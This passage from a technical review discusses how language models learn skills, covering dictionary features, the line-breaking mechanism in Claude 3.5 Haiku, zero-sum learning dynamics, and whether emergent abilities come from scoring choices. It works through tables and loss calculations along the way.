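Researchers can also look for skills in the activations of a trained model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct those activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by examining the text that activates it.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic large language model. They found features for quite abstract concepts, and these features were active for the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. Rarer concepts had their own features only in larger dictionaries.

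This resembles the Quantization Model, in which a larger network learns skills further down a list sorted by frequency. However, only the dictionary grew here, and the language model stayed the same. A small dictionary has to leave out most rare concepts even if the model learned them early, or learned everything gradually. The result supports the premise that text involves a great many concepts of very unequal frequency, but it is not evidence about the order in which a model learns them or how suddenly it does so.

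Dictionaries also don't give a fixed number of features, because one feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If we equated features with quanta, the number of quanta and how often each is used would depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Line breaking shows why it may be impossible to settle on a number of skills. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of limited width. The model receives a list of tokens, which does not show the layout, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the length of earlier lines and decide whether the next word will fit.

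The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that track the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. Two of the ten are active at most positions. The researchers also averaged the model's activity at every count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. The features are like markers along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features represent the positions in between.

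The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it, the loss rose sharply on line breaks but hardly at all on other tokens. Replacing the activity for one count with the activity for another changed whether the model predicted a break. Later attention heads rotate the curve to line it up with a similar curve for line width, which gives an estimate of the space left on the line.

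It is unclear how many skills this involves. We could count one for breaking lines, or four for estimating the length of each word, the length of the current line, the line width and the space left. We could also count ten features or 150 positions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that gradient clustering put line breaking in the smallest Pythia model into a single cluster. They consider the features and the curve two valid descriptions of the same mechanism, though the curve is often simpler.

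A count can also be more or less accurate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, five attention heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 per cent. Suppose that the next word is three characters too long for the line, and that the errors in a model's count are normally distributed. Suppose also that the probability the model gives to the right choice equals the chance that its estimate falls on the correct side. Its loss then depends on the accuracy of the count as follows.

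| Standard error of the count, in characters | Probability of the right choice | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

If the count became steadily more accurate during training, the loss on this token would fall smoothly without any hidden steps. Gurnee and colleagues examined only a finished model, so we don't know whether this happened. The model might have learned the whole curve abruptly, or the ten ranges one at a time. The study is much stronger evidence against a fixed list of indivisible skills than against sudden learning.

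The parts of the counting mechanism also have other uses. Some of the heads that find the start of the line also attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a new starting point. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew these heads' attention away from the start of the line and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. A skill can therefore share parts with other skills and fail when the context triggers the wrong use of those parts.

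### Gains that come with losses elsewhere

In the Quantization Model, learning a skill lowers the loss on some tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports quite different behavior in the loss on individual tokens, tracked in models of 14 million to 472 million parameters.

They began with a bend in the aggregate loss. On logarithmic axes, the loss falls along a steep line until roughly step 5,000 or 6,000 and then along a much flatter one, a change they call loss deceleration. In the smallest model, doubling the number of training steps removed about 11 per cent of the loss before the bend but only 0.9 per cent after it. (Their fits assume that the loss has no floor, so the approach to a floor may explain some of the flattening.)

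To see what changed at the bend, they compared the net improvement with the total movement of all the token losses. Their measure of interference is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. If no token gets worse, $D$ is 0, and if the gains and losses cancel completely, it is 1.

As training slowed, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. For every nat gained on the improving tokens, 0.33 nats are lost on others when $D$ is 0.5, and 0.90 nats when it is 0.95. Mircea and colleagues call this cancellation zero-sum learning. The average size of the changes also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduced the net improvement 1.5-fold, while the increase in cancellation reduced it tenfold.

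These figures rule out the possibility that skills only accumulate, because $D$ would then be zero throughout training. They are weaker evidence that conflict between tokens caused the slowdown. By definition, the net improvement equals the average size of the changes multiplied by $1-D$. If useful skills became rarer while token losses kept fluctuating at random by about 0.5 nats, a net improvement of 0.025 nats would give $D = 0.95$ even if no skill interfered with another.

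Some of the measured cancellation seems temporary. When Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints that were further apart, $D$ was lower, which would happen if many tokens got worse for a while and then recovered. In the *Rho-1* study of a different model, the loss rose over the whole period on only 12 per cent of tokens.

Mircea and colleagues also found that, as the decline in loss slowed, the gradients of different tokens increasingly pushed the same parameters in opposite directions. But this can happen without any conflict between skills. If a phrase has two equally likely continuations, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half. Examples of one continuation then push its probability up and examples of the other push it down, so the gradients cancel. A new skill can improve both predictions if it uses something earlier in the text that determines which continuation is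 right. If the choice is random, the cancellation is permanent and the remaining loss is part of the floor.

After the bend, larger models had less cancellation and improved faster. Doubling the number of steps cut the loss by 2.4 per cent in the 472-million-parameter model and by 0.9 per cent in the smallest. This fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that narrow networks learn rare tasks briefly and then lose them. Size may therefore help partly by protecting existing skills, as well as by making room for new ones. Much of the larger models' advantage at the bend has another cause, because it was already present by step 32, after only about 16 million tokens. Mircea and colleagues attribute that early lead mainly to larger gradients.

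Interference also makes single-token curves harder to interpret. A plateau may mean the model learned nothing relevant to the token, or that interference from one skill cancelled the gain from another. If a token's loss falls, rises and falls again, the model may have learned a new skill or recovered an old one. One test that would help tell these apart is to take a checkpoint from after the second fall and disable the mechanism behind the first. The loss should rise again if the model had recovered the old skill, and hardly change if an unrelated skill had replaced it.

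## Test scores on tasks that need one skill or many

People mostly judge language models by their scores on test tasks, not by their loss on single tokens. A score depends on the loss, the questions in the task, and the rule for marking answers. The questions and the marking rule can each make gradual learning look sudden, or hide sudden learning.

### Sudden gains in the models of 2020 to 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On tasks that test such an ability, the score stays close to chance over a range of model sizes and then rises well above it. The paper lists dozens of examples.

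| Task | Model family | Parameters at which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion |

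Other scores from the same period improved smoothly, including GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

The model size at which scores on a task rise above chance depends on the model as well as the task. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near chance. One possible reason, according to Wei and colleagues, is that PaLM's training data had more code and multilingual text than LaMDA's.

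Many of these examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. They rated tasks for "linearity", meaning gradual improvement with scale, and for "breakthroughness", meaning a sharp improvement at some scale. If $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the scores of models in order of size, the measure of a breakthrough is

$$\pm\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

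with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. Four models that score 5, 33, 62 and 90 per cent get a value of 3, which indicates steady progress. Scores of 5, 6, 7 and 90 get 85. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to an awkward case in between. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The measure depends as much on how flat the curve is before the jump as on the jump itself.

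### What the learning order predicts

Michaud and colleagues explain both kinds of task by where the required quanta lie in the Quantization Model's learning order. Performance on a task improves gradually if its quanta are spread widely along that order, and suddenly if the task needs only one quantum or several that lie close together.

"Close together" means close in proportion. The number of quanta in a model grows in proportion to its number of parameters, so quanta 10,000 to 20,000 all arrive within one doubling of size. A task that draws on quanta from the thousandth to the millionth improves over a thousandfold range of sizes. But researchers often compare models that differ greatly in size. The GPT-3 models available for testing in 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which left a 26-fold gap between the largest two. Scores on a task whose quanta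 all fell inside that gap would seem to jump, even if the task needed thousands of them.

Spreading out the quanta makes a score rise gradually only if the model earns credit for each one, as in a quiz where each question needs a different fact. If every question needs the same ten skills together, the score jumps when the model learns the last of them.

### Jumps that come from the marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that researchers create the jumps by their choice of score. The most common strict rule is exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. For a ten-token answer this gives:

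| Accuracy per token | Loss per token, in nats | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy on each part of a ten-part answer from 0.5 to 0.9 removes four of the five errors, on average, but the model still gets most answers wrong. The arithmetic is the same for a task that needs ten skills at once. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the task needs all ten skills or the marking rule gives credit only when all ten parts are right.

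The formula explains why small models score near zero, but less well why the score then rises so steeply. In the illustration that Schaeffer and colleagues use, the loss per token falls as a power law, $(c/N)^a$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exact-match score is then

$$e^{-L(c/N)^a} = e^{-(c'/N)^a}, \qquad c' = c\,L^{1/a}$$

This is the curve for a single token with a larger constant. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the rise towards larger models without making it any steeper. For the score to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss per token has to fall 22-fold. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, that would take about 6,700 times as many parameters. To fit the same rise into the 26-fold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, the exponent on the task's own tokens would have to be about 0.95. (A model that always outputs its most probable token can improve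 more abruptly, because this adds a threshold at each token.)

So a steep rise in scores still requires the loss on the task to fall unusually fast. Wei and colleagues measured this loss for LaMDA on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and unscrambling words. The loss was already improving while the scores were near zero, as the marking explanation predicts. But the loss also began to fall faster where the scores began to rise, so part of the jump came from the loss itself.

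### Experiments with other scores

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored outputs by exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly.

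They also generated more test problems. If a model's true accuracy is one in a thousand, it will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten, but it will get about ten answers right on a 10,000-problem test. On the larger tests, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

A survey of BIG-bench supported the same conclusion, with more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand appearing under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two scores. For several tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, a squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also induced apparent emergence in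 image models by changing the measure. The average error of networks that compress and reconstruct pictures fell smoothly with size, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

These results remove much of the evidence for sudden learning that people had drawn from test scores, but they are not evidence that the underlying skills develop gradually. Edit distance is averaged over digits and problems, which smooths out sudden gains. In Nanda's toy addition task, each digit had its own phase change. A model that learned each digit suddenly, one after another, would show steady progress in edit distance and a late jump in exact match. Four model sizes are far too few to show whether this happened in GPT-3. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that some abilities might really appear abruptly, and they consider the quanta a possible cause.

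Some jumps remain under a different score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists modular arithmetic, a task about the periodic table and two translation tasks as cases that the choice of score does not explain. Zhao and colleagues, who trained small transformers to add long numbers, replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer. This loss varies continuously with the model's probabilities, yet runs with different seeds still fell into separate groups, so exact-match scoring cannot be the only cause of the grouping. The result is only weak evidence about the number of skills involved, because the largest loss stays high until the model has mastered the last difficult digit and so, like exact match, depends on all the digits together.

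### Lower loss without knowing the answer

Multiple-choice tasks differ because the answer is often a single letter, so there are no errors to multiply. In January 2026, Michaud replied to Schaeffer and colleagues on this case, arguing that a model first learns to put its probability on the listed options. This lowers the loss even though the model cannot yet tell which option is right. Accuracy rises only when the model learns a further skill, which may still happen suddenly.

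Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and a small model gives each letter a probability of 1 per cent, with the rest spread over other words. Its loss on the right letter is 4.6 nats. Once the model has learned that one of the four letters must follow, it gives each 25 per cent and the loss drops to 1.4 nats. That is 70 per cent of the possible improvement, although the model is still guessing among the four letters. Learning which option is right would lower the loss further, and only this second skill improves accuracy among the four options.

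This explains how loss on a task can improve steadily while accuracy stays flat, without assuming that the ability itself was growing all along. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give some support for such an early stage. Some runs did not even produce answers in the right format, and others produced correctly formatted answers that were only guesses.

However, learning the format can't be the whole explanation for the LaMDA results. Wei and colleagues analysed three multiple-choice tasks with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 over the listed options, so learning the format could not lower the loss. The loss still fell, as did the corresponding loss on the wrong options. They attribute this to less extreme probabilities in larger models. With two options, a model that gives 99 per cent to one of them at random has an average loss of 2.3 nats. A model that gives each 50 per cent has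 a loss of 0.69 nats and is right equally often. A model can therefore also lower its loss by learning to hedge, without any knowledge of the answer.

The same applies to the Brier score. In the two-option example, the squared error on the right option drops from 0.49 to 0.25 when the model stops being overconfident. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could therefore have come from reduced overconfidence, even if the models still could not answer the questions.

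Michaud's reply leaves open whether the further skill arrives suddenly, and whether it is one skill or many. A simple measurement would help. If $M$ is the total probability on the listed options and $p_c$ the probability of the correct one, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\ln p_c = -\ln M \;-\; \ln\frac{p_c}{M}$$

The first part measures how well the model has learned the format, and the second measures how well it chooses between the options. If Michaud is right, the first part should fall early, but the second should not fall below 1.4 nats, the level of guessing among four options, until the model acquires the further skill. If the ability grows steadily and is hidden only by the scoring method, the second part should fall well before accuracy rises.

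*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) comes close to this test. It evaluated models throughout training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, and measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain value. The choice of metric alone can't easily explain this, since two of the three are continuous, but it is consistent with the models learning another necessary skill late in training.

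A common threshold is odd, though, for a test covering 57 subjects. A model presumably learns law, history and mathematics at different times, so the Quantization Model would predict a gradual rise. The threshold may exist because every question also needs a shared skill, such as matching an answer to its letter. A model that knew 60 per cent of the answers but lacked this skill would score 25 per cent by guessing. Once it acquired the skill, it would score 70 per cent, because it would still guess a quarter of the remaining answers correctly. Its score would jump even though its knowledge had grown gradually. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions without listed options and seeing whether the answers improved before the jump.

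### Do the parts come first?

If a task needs several skills, models should learn each skill no later than the task itself. The broadest test of this in real language models is Liu and colleagues' study of an implicit curriculum, which compared simple tasks with chains built from them. Minniti and colleagues cite it as evidence that models learn component tasks before composite ones.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than either component, as expected. In 19 cases it reached the threshold before one component, and in 3 it did so before both. If the three tasks were equally likely to reach the threshold in any order, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times. The tendency is strong, but 22 exceptions are too many for the components to be strict prerequisites as measured. The count of 54 is somewhat high because the checkpoints were about 20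 billion tokens apart and ties counted as the expected order. All three cases in which the composite came first involved the task of giving a word's first letter, so something particular to that task may be responsible.

Across all tasks, the order is copying, then changes of case and grammatical form, then translation, then multi-step problems. Frequency could explain much of this order, since copying comes up far more often in text than multi-step arithmetic does. In the toy tasks of Minniti and colleagues, changing only how often each task came up reversed the order of the parent and child tasks.

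Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without testing the model on that task. They represented each task by a vector, the average of the model's internal activity while it answered correctly. They then predicted the composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. Across nine models, the predictions were off by 0.105 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose to 0.240.

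They interpret the increase as a composition bottleneck, meaning that composite tasks share a further skill that their parts do not capture, which would be the ability to carry out two operations in sequence. But the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves fell only from 0.75 to 0.69 on average, so predictions from the simple tasks still showed fairly well when the composite would improve, and were mainly wrong about its level. Needing two steps at once could cause that error by itself. A model completes a chain less often than it gets either step right, so a prediction that averages the curves of simple tasks will tend to be too high. Comparing each composite's accuracy with the product of its components' accuracies would show whether a separate skill of composition is needed to explain the rest of the error.

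### From loss to scores

In the Quantization Model, two networks that trained on the same kind of text and have the same aggregate loss have learned the same quanta, so they should get the same score on any task. The score would depend only on the loss, but it could still jump as the loss falls. The threshold in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* is consistent with this. In practice, loss and task scores are less closely linked. Liu and colleagues cite several studies to support the view that aggregate loss does not directly track performance on tasks.

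Other researchers leave out the loss and predict scores from the amount of training computation. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a smooth formula to 12 variants of two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the formula, the score rises with computation $C$ as

$$1 - e^{-A(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}$$

multiplied by a similar term for the length of the prompt, which contains worked examples, and by a penalty for prompts that are too long. The average error was 0.010 for arithmetic reasoning, 0.037 for common-sense reasoning and 0.007 for translation.

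The good fit is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the training computation of the 12 variants differed by only a factor of two. Predictions for five other models are a better test, because their training computation covered about an 80-fold range. On arithmetic, the largest error was 0.07, so a big unexpected jump within that range is unlikely. On common-sense reasoning, the formula underestimated the score of one small model, Gemma-2-2B, by 0.26.

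Each of these scores also averages over many kinds of question. The arithmetic score combines four collections of problems, from school word problems to competition mathematics, which presumably draw on many skills that models learn at different sizes. The Quantization Model would predict a smooth average for such a mixture, but gradual learning would also produce one. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers would have to follow single questions across many model sizes and seeds, and measure the format and the choice of answer separately.
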